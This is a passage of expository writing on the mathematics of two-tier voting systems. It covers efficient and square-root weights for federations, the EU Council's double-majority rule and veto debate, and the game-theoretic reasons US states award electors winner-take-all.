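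Results differ in typical elections. Borodin and colleagues simulated 208 settings, mostly with 500 voters and 50 candidates placed at random in a four-dimensional space, and ran 1,000 elections in each. In one version, a boundary separated the two parties' supporters, and in the other, party membership was random. The table shows the number of settings in which one system had a significantly lower average loss. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst result in a pairwise contest is better than any other candidate's worst result.

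| Rule | Separated parties: primary better | Separated parties: direct better | Random parties: primary better | Random parties: direct better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 183 | 7 | 203 | 0 |
| STV | 8 | 178 | 152 | 13 |
| Borda | 2 | 202 | 8 | 179 |
| Maximin | 0 | 207 | 0 | 208 |
| Copeland | 0 | 207 | 0 | 208 |

Plurality benefits from primaries because it handles a crowded field badly, and the final reduces the field to two. Rules that already use each voter's whole ranking have little to gain from a final and can lose a good compromise candidate in a primary. The case for primaries is therefore strongest where voters mark only one name. The counts don't measure the size of the advantage, and the margins varied widely in both directions.

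A federation could do the same by holding a national vote among its district winners. The $5 - 2/k$ bound for a random district winner implies that at least one winner costs no more than five times the minimum. If all voters then choose among the winners with Plurality Matching, the result costs at most three times as much as the best winner, and so at most 15 times the minimum, for any number of equal districts. The best known two-stage procedure without chance has a stronger guarantee, a factor of 11, but its second stage requires each district winner's ranking of all the options, while a national vote needs only a second round of ballots.

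## How much weight each member of a federation should have

When the members of a federation vote yes or no on a proposal, the final count does not reflect the margins inside each member. But the system's designers can estimate how large those margins tend to be and set the members' weights accordingly. They must also choose a threshold, the share of the total weight that a proposal needs to pass.

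### The most efficient weights

Barberà and Jackson look for the weights and threshold that maximize expected social welfare. Let $u_k$ be citizen $k$'s gain if the proposal passes, which is negative if the citizen prefers the status quo. A fully informed council would pass the proposal whenever these gains sum to more than zero. A real council knows only how its members voted, so it should pass the proposal whenever the expected sum, given those votes, is positive.

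Barberà and Jackson assume that opinion in one country is independent of opinion in the others. Each country's vote then provides information only about its own citizens, and the expected sum splits into one term per country. Let

$$a_i = E\Big[\sum_{k \in i} u_k \,\Big|\, i \text{ votes yes}\Big], \qquad b_i = -E\Big[\sum_{k \in i} u_k \,\Big|\, i \text{ votes no}\Big].$$

So $a_i$ is what country $i$'s citizens can expect to gain from the proposal if their representative votes for it, and $b_i$ is what they can expect to lose from it if their representative votes against. The efficient rule passes the proposal when

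$$\sum_{\text{yes}} a_i > \sum_{\text{no}} b_i .$$

No rule based on the same votes can do better on average, because this one picks the better option for every possible combination of votes. Adding the $b_i$ of the countries that voted yes to both sides gives

$$\sum_{\text{yes}} (a_i + b_i) > \sum_{\text{all}} b_i ,$$

which is an ordinary weighted vote. (Barberà and Jackson give an example that they say no weighted vote can reproduce, but the rearrangement works there too.)

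Suppose that in every country the harm a rejected proposal would have done is $\gamma$ times the benefit an accepted one brings, so that $b_i = \gamma a_i$. The weights and the threshold can then be set separately. The weights are proportional to $a_i$, because $\gamma$ is the same for every country and cancels when we compare them. The threshold is a share $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ of the total weight, whatever the sizes of the countries. A proposal therefore needs half the weight if losses and gains are equally large ($\gamma = 1$), and two thirds if losses are twice as large ($\gamma = 2$).

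Suppose three countries have one, one and three citizens, and the large country's three citizens always agree. The weights are 1, 1 and 3. With $\gamma = 1$ the large country decides everything alone. With $\gamma = 2$ it needs the support of a small country to pass a proposal, so the two small countries can block it together. The large country has much less control when $\gamma = 2$, although the weights are the same.

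A country's weight should depend on more than its population. A large country whose dictator ignores public opinion should have less weight than a small country with a responsive government, because the dictator's vote provides no information about what the citizens want. A country should also have more weight if its citizens care more about the decision. Barberà and Jackson leave out how much citizens care when they calculate weights, partly because nobody can measure it well and partly to treat people equally. They assume that each citizen gains or loses 1 from a decision and that the representative follows the majority. A country's weight is then its expected margin, the average number of people by which its majority exceeds its minority.

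### Between the square root and proportionality

If each of the five citizens in the same three countries instead decides by flipping a coin, the margin in the country of three is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, so the expected margin is 1.5. The efficient weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries outvote the third, as if each had one vote.

| Rule | Cases in which the minority wins, out of 32 | Expected social welfare |
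|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 0 | 1.875 |
| One vote per country | 2 | 1.75 |
| Votes proportional to population | 6 | 1.5 |

Proportional weights do worst here because they let two citizens of the large country overrule the other three people in the federation.

The calculation used earlier for inversions gives an average margin of $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ in a large country of $n$ citizens who vote by coin flip. That is about 800 votes for a million citizens and 1,600 for four million. A country four times as large gets only twice the weight, because most of the additional votes cancel out. If all the citizens of a country vote the same way, the margin is the whole population, and the larger country gets four times the weight.

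Barberà and Jackson connect these extremes with a model of opinion blocks. Each country consists of equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks are independent. With an odd number $N$ of blocks of $p$ people each, the weight is

$$p \cdot \frac{N}{2^{N-1}} \binom{N-1}{(N-1)/2} .$$

An additional block then leaves the weight unchanged, since it is equally likely to increase or reduce the margin. The authors study two versions:

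- **Blocks of fixed size.** A larger country has more blocks. Its weight grows roughly with the square root of its population, once it has more than a few blocks.
- **A fixed number of blocks.** A larger country has larger blocks, and its weight is proportional to its population.

By the Council's 2026 population figures, Germany has about 140 times as many people as Malta. Germany would get about 12 times Malta's weight under a square-root rule and about 140 times under a proportional one. Barberà and Jackson think the right ratio is somewhere in between. Malta surely contains more than one block of opinion, but probably fewer than Germany.

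Results from actual elections favor weights close to proportional to population. Maaser and Napel (2009), in *More on Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, cite studies of two-party elections by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, in which larger electorates had only slightly closer results in percentage terms. They suggest that weights might grow with the 0.9 power of population, so a country four times as large would get about 3.5 times the weight.

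### The majority deficit

In 1999, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover measured departures from majority rule by the majority deficit, which is the number of votes by which the winning side trailed among all voters, or zero if the majority won. They showed that if voters are independent and a proposal needs half the total weight to pass, weights proportional to the square root of population minimise the average deficit. This is the second square-root rule; the first, by Lionel Penrose, concerns influence.

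The result follows from the efficient weights. Let $P$ be the popular margin, counting yes votes as +1 and no votes as −1, and let $v$ be +1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails. If everyone cares equally, social welfare is $vP$. This equals $|P|$ when the majority wins and $-|P|$ when it loses, so

$$E[vP] = E|P| - 2\,E[\text{majority deficit}] .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the voting rule, so maximising welfare is the same as minimising the mean majority deficit. In the example with five citizens, the mean deficit is 0.0625 with one vote per country and 0.1875 with proportional votes. In both cases, the deficit is half the welfare lost.

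The equation holds for any pattern of opinion, so the two aims differ only when some people care more than others. Barberà and Jackson instead describe the aims as different on the grounds that the deficit ignores how large the majority is when it wins. They say the aims lead to the same weights in the special case of large countries with independent voters.

### When citizens' votes are correlated

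Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, use a related measure, the expected squared difference between the popular margin and the weighted result in the council. If countries are independent of one another, each can be treated alone. For a country with margin $S$ and weight $g$, the expected squared difference is

$$g^2 - 2g\,E|S| + E[S^2],$$

and the minimum is at $g = E|S|$. The best weight is again the expected margin, whatever the pattern of opinion inside the country. What remains is to find out how that margin depends on population.

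In the main model, each country has a prevailing opinion $\zeta$ on each proposal, between −1 and +1, and every citizen independently votes yes with probability $(1+\zeta)/2$. The expected margin in a large country with $n$ citizens is about $n\,E|\zeta|$. If prevailing opinions are equally strong on average in all countries, the weights should be proportional to population.

The square root rule holds only if $\zeta$ is always zero, and even tiny departures from zero invalidate it. Suppose national opinion always leans one way or the other by 50.5 to 49.5 percent. In a country of a million voters, this lean produces a margin of 10,000 votes, while coin flips alone would produce about 800 on average.

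If the whole federation shares one prevailing opinion, almost all countries vote the same way, and the distribution of weights hardly matters. A shared national swing made inversions rare for the same reason.

Kirsch and Langner also discuss the Curie–Weiss model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Here citizens influence one another directly. The probability of a particular set of votes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each +1 or −1, is proportional to

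$$\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{2n}\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2\Big),$$

where the coupling $\beta$ measures how strongly people tend to agree. The best weight in a large country is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi(1-\beta)}} \ \text{ if } \beta < 1, \qquad m(\beta)\, n \ \text{ if } \beta > 1,$$

where $m(\beta)$ is the positive solution of $\tanh(\beta m) = m$. Below the critical value of 1, influence between citizens raises the weight but leaves the square root in place. Above it, the country takes sides as a whole and its weight is proportional to its population.

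Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, show how to estimate $\beta$ from past votes. The method works for each country separately:

1. Take the margin in each past vote, square it, and average the squares. Call the result $T$.
2. If $T$ is comparable to $n$, the coupling is weak. The model's average squared margin is then about $n/(1-\beta)$, so the estimate is $\beta = 1 - n/T$.
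3. If $T$ is comparable to $n^2$, the coupling is strong. Then $\sqrt T/n$ estimates $m(\beta)$, and the equation for $m$ gives $\beta$.
4. Insert the estimate into the formula for the weight.

An earlier paper, *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025), estimated $\beta$ by maximum likelihood, which requires summing over all $2^n$ possible sets of votes. This is impractical for a country. The new method takes the same small amount of computation for any population, and its probability of a serious error falls exponentially as the number of past votes grows.

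For example, if margins in a country of a million are typically about 2,000 votes, $\beta$ is 0.75 and the weight is about 1,600. If the country typically splits 55 to 45, the margin is 100,000, $\beta$ is about 1.003 and the weight is 100,000. Ordinary national majorities therefore correspond to couplings barely above the critical value, and the method gives no estimate for samples too close to that value. The model also implies that a strongly coupled country splits by nearly the same margin on every issue, but actual referendum margins vary more than that. Since the best weight is the expected margin, one could average past margins without using the model. Both approaches require national votes on the kinds of proposals the council decides, such as directives, and few countries hold such votes.

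The two countries in this example have equal populations, yet one gets more than 60 times the weight of the other. This makes sense in terms of welfare, because gains and losses nearly cancel in an evenly divided country. But the divided country's citizens would have almost no say merely because they disagree with one another.

### Equal influence for each citizen

Penrose had a different aim in 1946. He wanted every citizen of the federation to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. For a citizen to be decisive, the rest of the country must be tied and the country's vote must be decisive in the council. If everyone flips a coin, the probability of a tie among the others is about

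$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

or 1 in 1,250 for a country of a million and 1 in 2,500 for a country of four million. To compensate, the larger country must be decisive in the council twice as often. Penrose's square-root law therefore says that a country's chance of being decisive should be proportional to the square root of its population. The law applies to this chance and not to the weight itself, though in a council with many members the two are usually close to proportional.

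Multiplying the tie probability by $n$ gives the expected margin, $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. When voters are independent, a citizen is on the winning side more than half the time only because that citizen's vote is sometimes decisive, so welfare and influence go together. This is no longer true when votes are correlated. If a country of a million always leans 52 to 48 one way or the other, its expected margin is 40,000, but an exact tie practically never happens. Its citizens are still on the winning side more than half the time, although their votes practically never decide the result.

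Maaser and Napel extend the idea to decisions with many possible outcomes, such as the size of a budget. Each citizen has a preferred point on a line, each representative adopts the position of the country's median citizen, and the council adopts the position of the weighted median representative. A citizen decides the outcome if they are the median citizen of the country whose representative is the weighted median of the council.

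In a country of $n$ people, each citizen has a $1/n$ chance of being the median, so citizens have equal influence only if their country's chance of deciding is proportional to $n$. If all citizens' positions come from the same distribution, this roughly requires square-root weights rather than proportional ones. The medians of large countries vary less and tend to lie near the centre, where the council's median is, so a country's chance of deciding is roughly proportional to its weight times $\sqrt n$. In simulations, Maaser and Napel found that weights of $n^{0.5}$ came close to equal influence for a wide range of population sizes.

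This result is as fragile as the others. Maaser and Napel let citizens' positions within each EU country cover an interval of length 1, and shifted each country's interval by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best exponent rose from about 0.5 to 0.94. The shift is small, but it is larger than the random variation in even Malta's median, so it removes the large countries' advantage of being closer to the centre. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a 2012 paper by Maaser and Napel reached a similar conclusion when the aim was instead to match the outcome of a direct vote.

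Defenders of the square root rule reply that a constitution should last for generations and shouldn't depend on who happens to agree with whom, so they would design it as if all citizens were interchangeable. Maaser and Napel answer that if people were no more like their compatriots than like foreigners, the only reason to keep countries as voting units would be the practical difficulty of regrouping everyone into equal districts. Their argument seems stronger, because it requires only that compatriots be somewhat alike and doesn't depend on predicting which countries will be allies.

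### Where the aims part

Efficient weights can treat citizens very unequally. Barberà and Jackson calculate how citizens fare in three countries made up of independent blocks of equal size. The table converts their figures into the probability that a citizen's preferred option wins.

| Blocks in each country | Efficient rule | Citizen of a small country | Citizen of the large country |
|---|---|---|---|
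| 1, 1, 3 | Any two countries decide | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1, 1, 5 | Any two countries decide | 75% | 59.4% |
| 1, 1, 7 | The large country decides | 50% | 65.6% |

With seven blocks, the large country's expected margin is 2.19, which is more than the two small countries' margins combined, so their votes no longer affect the outcome. This rule gives the highest total, but nobody who wanted to treat citizens equally would choose it.

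If every country has the same number of blocks, citizens of larger countries never do worse than others, and usually do better. Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens, whose work Maaser and Napel summarise, found that in this situation, where opinion is correlated within countries, proportional weights maximise total welfare, but giving all citizens the same expected welfare calls for one vote per country.

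Efficient weights stay the same whatever threshold the federation chooses, but the weights that best equalise citizens' influence on a line depend on it. In one of Maaser and Napel's simulated federations, the best exponent was 0.49 when decisions needed half the weight, 0.62 at 70 percent and 0.80 at 80 percent. A high threshold moves the decisive position away from the centre, where the large countries usually are, so they need more weight to compensate. Even with the best exponent, citizens' influence is much less equal at a high threshold than under simple majority.

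### From Nice to the double majority

The Council of the European Union has used several systems of weights. From 1958 to 1973 its predecessor had six members with weights of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's single vote never made a difference, because it could only do so if the other votes in favor came to exactly 11, and all the other weights were even.

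The Treaty of Nice, agreed in 2000, assigned the future 27 members a total of 345 votes and required 255 of them, or 73.9 percent. The draft constitution of 2003 replaced these weights with population itself and lowered the threshold to 65 percent. Barberà and Jackson compare both with their models of opinion blocks. Efficient weights for blocks of a million people account for 96 percent of the variation in the Nice weights, while population accounts for 81 percent. The draft constitution's weights match the model with a fixed number of blocks exactly. So Nice was roughly efficient if large countries are more divided than small ones, and the draft was efficient if all countries are equally divided. (The comparison leaves out the additional conditions in both texts, such as the draft's requirement of support from 55 percent of countries.)

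A good overall fit can hide large errors for individual countries. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) points out that Germany and Romania had significantly less voting power under the Treaty of Nice than the square root rule would have given them.

Likewise, a threshold of 73.9 percent is efficient if opponents lose almost three times as much from a change as supporters gain, and a threshold of 65 percent is efficient if they lose 1.86 times as much. The Nice threshold also made it very hard to decide anything. The theory does not determine how cautious a union should be. In *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, Grimmett (2018) concludes that politicians, informed by theory, should choose the threshold in a square-root system.

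The constitution never took effect, but the Treaty of Lisbon kept its double majority. Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for square-root weights at the June 2007 summit. Under the double majority rule, which has applied since November 2014, a proposal passes if it is supported by at least 55 percent of the countries (now 15) with at least 65 percent of the population, or by all but three countries.

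No single set of weights can reproduce this rule. Suppose one winning group has exactly 15 countries and more than enough people, and another has many countries but barely 65 percent of the population. If the first group trades Malta and Luxembourg for the second group's Denmark, the first falls to 14 countries and the second falls below 65 percent of the population. Both groups now lose, although together they have the same members as before. With a single set of weights, their combined weight would be unchanged, so they couldn't both fall below the threshold. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, prove that for the 28 members and populations of 2014, reproducing the rule takes eight weighted votes, all of which a proposal must pass.

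When countries' opinions are independent of one another, the efficient rule under Barberà and Jackson's assumptions is always a single weighted vote, so total welfare can't justify the double majority. Justifying it would require opinions that are correlated across countries, or a further aim such as respect for countries as equals.

We can still compare the influence it gives each country with the two standards of equal influence. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculate two indices of voting power. The Banzhaf index, which is the relevant one for Penrose's law, counts the combinations of other countries' votes in which a country is decisive. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a country turns a coalition into a winning one when countries join in random order. Maaser and Napel show that this index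 should be proportional to population once countries differ somewhat in opinion. The table gives each country's percentage share of the total, and the square-root column is calculated from the same population figures.

| Country | Square root of population | Banzhaf index | Population | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.1 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| France | 9.0 | 10.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
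| Poland | 6.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Netherlands | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Ireland | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Malta | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

By Penrose's standard, the largest and smallest countries have too much influence, and those from Poland down to Ireland have too little. The population test favours the large countries and the requirement of 15 countries favours the small ones, but neither helps the countries in between. By the proportional standard, Germany has about the right influence, France and Poland have too little, and the smallest countries have several times their share. Kovács and colleagues leave out the provision about three countries, which hardly affects these figures, because earlier work found only 19 groups of 24 countries that lack 65 percent of the population.

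### Enlargement and the veto

New members would change this balance even if the rules stayed the same. Kovács and colleagues first consider adding six Western Balkan countries. The EU's population would grow by only 3.9 percent, but the number of countries needed for a majority would rise from 15 to 19. This would make the country requirement more important, so the smallest current members would gain influence despite making up a smaller share of the union, while the largest would lose the most.

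If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would have a smaller share of the voting power than it has today. Germany's Banzhaf index would fall from 12.2 to 10.1 percent. Ukraine would rank fifth, ahead of Poland, although this depends on a pre-war population estimate of nearly 41 million.

The political debate in 2026 has been more about where countries should keep a veto than about weights. In October the European Commission proposed replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting for opening stages of accession talks, for sanctions and for measures against tax fraud, according to h.ua's *Єврокомісія схвалила пакет реформ для розширення ЄС* (2026). Lrytas' *ES* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to prepare the EU for more than 30 members without changing the Lisbon Treaty. In BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, Nikolaos Tzifakis notes that the treaties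 don't require unanimity at the intermediate stages of accession talks, and that the practice comes only from each candidate's negotiating framework.

Andrew Duff wants to go further and has called for the Commission to propose a change to the treaties, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (2026). Before the Commission published its plan, he argued in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that more abstention and more cooperation among smaller groups of countries would not prevent deadlock in the institutions.

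In Barberà and Jackson's model, a veto is an extreme threshold. With 27 countries of equal weight, unanimity is efficient only if opponents lose at least 26 times as much as supporters gain. With weights proportional to population, Malta's veto is efficient only if the factor is more than 700. Kovács and colleagues regard the veto as the main protection for medium-sized countries. A few decisions, such as one that threatens a country's security, might come close to the lower figure, but it seems very unlikely that opening a stage of accession talks would.

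The proposal can itself be vetoed, because all 27 governments must agree to the change (h.ua, *Єврокомісія готує реформу для обходу вето та розширення ЄС*, 2026), including any that have used their vetoes to hold up a candidate. EU leaders discussed enlargement at their October summit, but how to make it work was still largely unresolved, according to Sabourin and Gianesello's *‘Preparing for a wider EU’ is only half the challenge for Ukraine* (2026).

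## Why states give all their votes to one winner

A treaty or constitution usually fixes each member's voting weight, but it may let the member divide that weight. A country in the Council of the European Union must cast its whole weight one way. An American state, however, can split its electors, because Article II of the Constitution has each state appoint them "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". Almost every state gives them all to one candidate, so the size of the winner's margin in the state does not affect the electoral vote.

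### A game between groups

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *The winner-take-all dilemma*, treat this choice as a game. Each group $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and its members vote on two options, +1 and −1. The margin $\theta_i$ is the share of members who prefer +1 minus the share who prefer −1, so a 60–40 split is a margin of 0.2. Before the vote, each group chooses a rule $\phi_i$ that turns its margin into a lead in weight. Under winner-take-all, $\phi_i$ is +1 or −1, whichever sign the margin has. Under the proportional rule, $\phi_i(\theta_i) = \theta_i$. The outcome is the sign of

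$$\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\theta_i),$$

and a coin flip settles ties. A citizen gets 1 if the preferred option wins and −1 otherwise, and each group maximises its own members' average expected payoff. A payoff of $p$ means that a member's preferred option wins with probability $(1+p)/2$.

Suppose a group favours +1, even narrowly. Moving more of its weight to +1 can only make +1 more likely to win, whatever rules the other groups use, and this raises the group's average payoff. So winner-take-all is never worse for a group than any other rule. If no group has more than half the total weight, winner-take-all is also better in some circumstances, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy.

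### Three equal states

Suppose three states have equal weight, and each state's margin is equally likely to be anything between −1 and +1, independently of the others. The table shows the expected payoffs by how many states use winner-take-all, with the rest dividing their votes proportionally.

| States using winner-take-all | Payoff in those states | Payoff in proportional states |
|---|---|---|
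| 0 | – | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.250 | – |

The first state to switch to winner-take-all gains a lot. Suppose it favours A by 60 to 40 while the other two favour B by 55 to 45 and 60 to 40. B wins under the proportional rule because the margins sum to −0.1, but A wins if the first state gives A its whole weight. After the switch, the first state's majority loses only if the other two states lean against it by a combined margin of more than 1, which happens one time in eight. The state's payoff is $\tfrac12(\tfrac78 - \tfrac18) = 0.375$, where $\tfrac12$ is the average size of its margin.

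The other two states fall to 0.167, and either can rise to 0.250 by switching too. After that, the third state's rule no longer matters, because that state can only break a tie between the other two. All three end up with 0.250, less than the 0.271 they had at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than they could have been.

### What an efficient rule needs

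Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that the dilemma arises whenever no group has more than half the weight, even if opinion is correlated between groups or some groups usually favour one side. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no other arrangement makes some group better off without making another worse off. Any efficient arrangement maximises a weighted sum of the groups' payoffs, with some weights $q_i$. If $d$ is the outcome, +1 or −1, that sum is

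$$E\Big[d \sum_i q_i\theta_i\Big],$$

so $d$ must have the same sign as $\sum_i q_i\theta_i$. An efficient outcome therefore depends on the size of the margins. Under winner-take-all it depends only on their signs. If one state strongly favours A, another slightly favours B and the rest are nearly tied, A should win. If the first state's preference is slight and the second's is strong, B should win. The signs can be the same in both cases, so winner-take-all gives the same winner.

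This proves that at least one other arrangement is better for every group, but some reforms may not be. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with a union of Florida and New York, with 29 electoral votes each, and Wyoming, with 3.

| State | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Direct vote | Margins count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
| New York | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
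| Wyoming | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two states can outvote the third, so Wyoming has as much influence as Florida. Wyoming would lose almost all of that influence under the proportional rule or a direct vote. The last column is the only one in which all three states gain, and there Florida and New York give up the advantage of their size.

A state's rule for allocating its votes can also be seen as a report of its margin. A state that uses winner-take-all always reports that its citizens are unanimous. In the working-paper version of the article, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) prove that no efficient procedure can remove the incentive to exaggerate this way unless one group decides everything.

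### The cost in the Electoral College

With many states of moderate size, independent margins and no favourite, state $i$'s payoff is approximately

$$\frac{2\,w_i\,E[\theta\,\phi_i(\theta)]}{\sqrt{2\pi\,E[\phi(\theta)^2]\sum_j w_j^2}},$$

where $\phi$ in the denominator is the rule that the states in general use. The numerator depends on the state's own rule. If margins are spread evenly between −1 and +1, switching from proportional to winner-take-all raises $E[\theta\phi_i]$ from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 50 percent for a state that switches alone. If all states switch, the denominator also rises, by 73 percent, because the other states' combined lead varies more and any one state is less likely to change the result. Each state is left with $1.5/1.73$, or 87 percent, of its proportional payoff. This is the same $\sqrt3/2$ that gave an inversion rate of one sixth.

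Kikuchi and Koriyama checked the approximation by simulating 10 billion elections with the number of electoral votes each state had in 2020. The district column shows a simplified version of the method used in Maine and Nebraska. In this version, each state gives two electors to its statewide winner and divides the others proportionally.

| Electoral votes | Winner-take-all | Proportional | District version | Winner-take-all as share of proportional |
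|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Wyoming and seven others) | 0.0113 | 0.0133 | 0.0167 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.0378 | 0.0443 | 0.0461 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.0762 | 0.0891 | 0.0885 | 86% |
| 38 (Texas) | 0.1494 | 0.1729 | 0.1677 | 86% |
| 55 (California) | 0.2356 | 0.2614 | 0.2507 | 90% |

Every state would be better off if all of them divided their electors proportionally, though the gains look smaller when expressed as probabilities. A Californian's preferred candidate would win 63.1 percent of the time instead of 61.8 percent, and a Wyoming voter's would win 50.7 percent of the time instead of 50.6 percent.

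A state would lose more by abandoning winner-take-all on its own than it would gain if every state abandoned it. The formula gives a state with nine electoral votes 0.034 when all states use winner-take-all, about 0.023 if it alone switches to proportional division, and 0.040 if all states switch.

Unlike proportional division, a direct vote would also remove small states' extra electors. Replacing electors with population in the formula gives Wyoming a payoff of about 0.004, roughly a third of what it has now. So the smallest states have a reason to oppose a direct vote, even in a model where everyone gains from proportional division.

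### Which premises matter

Winner-take-all is never worse for a state, whatever the weights are, so a state can choose it without knowing how many electors the next census will give it or its neighbours. The weights only affect how much each state loses from the dilemma.

The assumption that everyone cares equally matters more. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that their results still hold if some citizens care more than others, provided that $\theta_i$ measures the difference between the group's payoffs from the two options. But a state's best strategy is then to give all its weight to the option with the higher total value to its citizens, which may be the minority's choice. The theory therefore explains why a state votes as a bloc better than why it follows the majority.

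The argument fails when there are three options. Suppose 40 percent of a state's voters rank A first, 35 percent rank B first, and 25 percent rank C first and B second. Winner-take-all by plurality gives every elector to A, although 60 percent of voters prefer B to A. If only A and B have a chance nationally, the state would have served its citizens better by dividing its electors. Kikuchi and Koriyama leave this case open because it depends on how voters would respond strategically.

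The least realistic premise is that a state acts for its average citizen. State legislatures choose the rule, and the parties that control them want their own candidate to win. In a state that reliably votes for the party in control, winner-take-all serves both the party and the average citizen. But if a party controls the legislature of a state that its presidential candidate usually loses, it would gain from splitting the electors, even though most of the state's voters would be worse off.

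The comparison with the proportional rule assumes that opinions in different states are independent. A shared national swing makes inversions rarer and also reduces the loss from the dilemma.

### How winner-take-all spread

In early American presidential elections, some state legislatures chose the electors themselves, some states elected them by district, and others held a statewide vote for a whole slate, known as the general ticket. According to *Every Vote Equal*, a book by supporters of a national popular vote, 21 of the 26 states changed their method at least once between 1789 and 1836. Massachusetts changed its method in each of the first ten elections.

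The best evidence for a strategic motive comes from 1800, when Virginia, the state with the most electors, adopted the general ticket. According to FairVote's *How the Electoral College Became Winner-Take-All*, Thomas Jefferson, the Virginian who won that election, said everyone agreed that choosing electors by district "would be best, if it could be general". But ten states were already choosing their electors through the legislature or by general ticket, and he thought it folly for the other six not to do the same. Jefferson had lost the 1796 election by three electoral votes, and would have won if two of his strongholds had used winner-take-all. Massachusetts responded to Virginia's change by having its legislature choose the electors, so that John Adams would get them all.

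Jefferson preferred districts everywhere to winner-take-all everywhere, but he didn't want his state to be the only one using districts, which is the dilemma in the model. His reasoning differs from the theory only in that he treated other states' behaviour as the reason to switch to winner-take-all, whereas in the three-state example the first state to switch gains the most.

Other parts of the history fit less well. If winner-take-all was always the best choice, states should have adopted it quickly, but 1828 was the first election in which most of them used it, and it became predominant by 1832. Massachusetts also shows that a state could vote as a bloc without holding a popular vote. Robert Ross, writing in the journal *Publius*, finds that supporters of the general ticket developed a principled defence of it in the 1820s, when Congress was debating an amendment to require districts.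 They argued that it best represented the majority in each state. Strategy probably explains much of the change, but some people also came to regard the state as the proper unit of decision.

Maine has used the district method since 1972 and Nebraska since 1992. The theory implies that both would do better by returning to winner-take-all. They lose little by keeping the district method, since neither state has ever given more than one elector to the candidate who lost statewide. In 2020 and 2024 the two split votes cancelled out, because Maine gave one to Trump and Nebraska gave one to his Democratic opponent. When Nebraska Republicans tried to restore winner-take-all in 2024, a Democratic leader in the Maine legislature said that Maine would do the same, and the attempt failed. The model does not include such threats because each state chooses its method only once.

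### Changing the rule state by state or for everyone

In 2004, Colorado voters rejected a ballot measure to divide the state's nine electors in proportion to its popular vote, with 34.1 percent in favor. Beisbart and Bovens later calculated that Coloradans would have been worse off under the measure, both in a coin-flip model and in one based on past results.

A constitutional amendment could bind all the states at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Destroying the Electoral College*, which opposes a national popular vote, notes that an amendment needs two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block one. *Exploring the Effects on the Electoral College* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) counts at least 700 proposals to change or abolish the Electoral College. In 1950 the Senate approved proportional division by 64 votes to 27, but the House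 rejected it. In 1969 the House approved a direct election by 338 to 70, but a filibuster stopped it in the Senate.

Proportional division also works less well when states can only award whole electors. A state with four electors would split them two and two unless one candidate won more than 62.5 percent of the vote. In the coin-flip model, where every state is nearly tied, a state with an even number of electors never affects the result, and one with an odd number shifts it by a single elector, whatever its size. Beisbart and Bovens therefore found that proportional division in every state increased the average majority deficit in that model. In their model based on past results, it cut the deficit by a factor of 3.4. The second result is the better guide, because few states are nearly tied.

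In Kikuchi and Koriyama's table, every state prefers the district method to winner-take-all, and states with up to 16 electoral votes also prefer it to the proportional rule. But the table assumes that district electors are divided proportionally, which Maine and Nebraska don't do. A state with three electors has only one district, so under their method it would still be using winner-take-all and would not get the 48 percent gain that the table implies. In larger states, whoever draws the House districts would also influence the presidential election.

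### The interstate compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is meant to solve the coordination problem without a constitutional amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*, member states keep their existing rules until the compact takes effect, and must then give their electors to the winner of the national popular vote. It takes effect only if states with at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes have enacted it by 20 July of an election year.

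This trigger removes the disadvantage of moving first and makes leaving unattractive. If a member withdraws and the others still have 270 votes, the national winner still becomes president. If they fall below 270, all the members return to their old rules. Either way, the state that leaves does not get the advantage that the lone switcher gets in the three-state example.

Maryland was the first state to join the National Popular Vote compact, in 2007. The latest was Virginia, whose governor signed the bill in April 2026, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*. According to National Popular Vote, the other members are the District of Columbia, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington.

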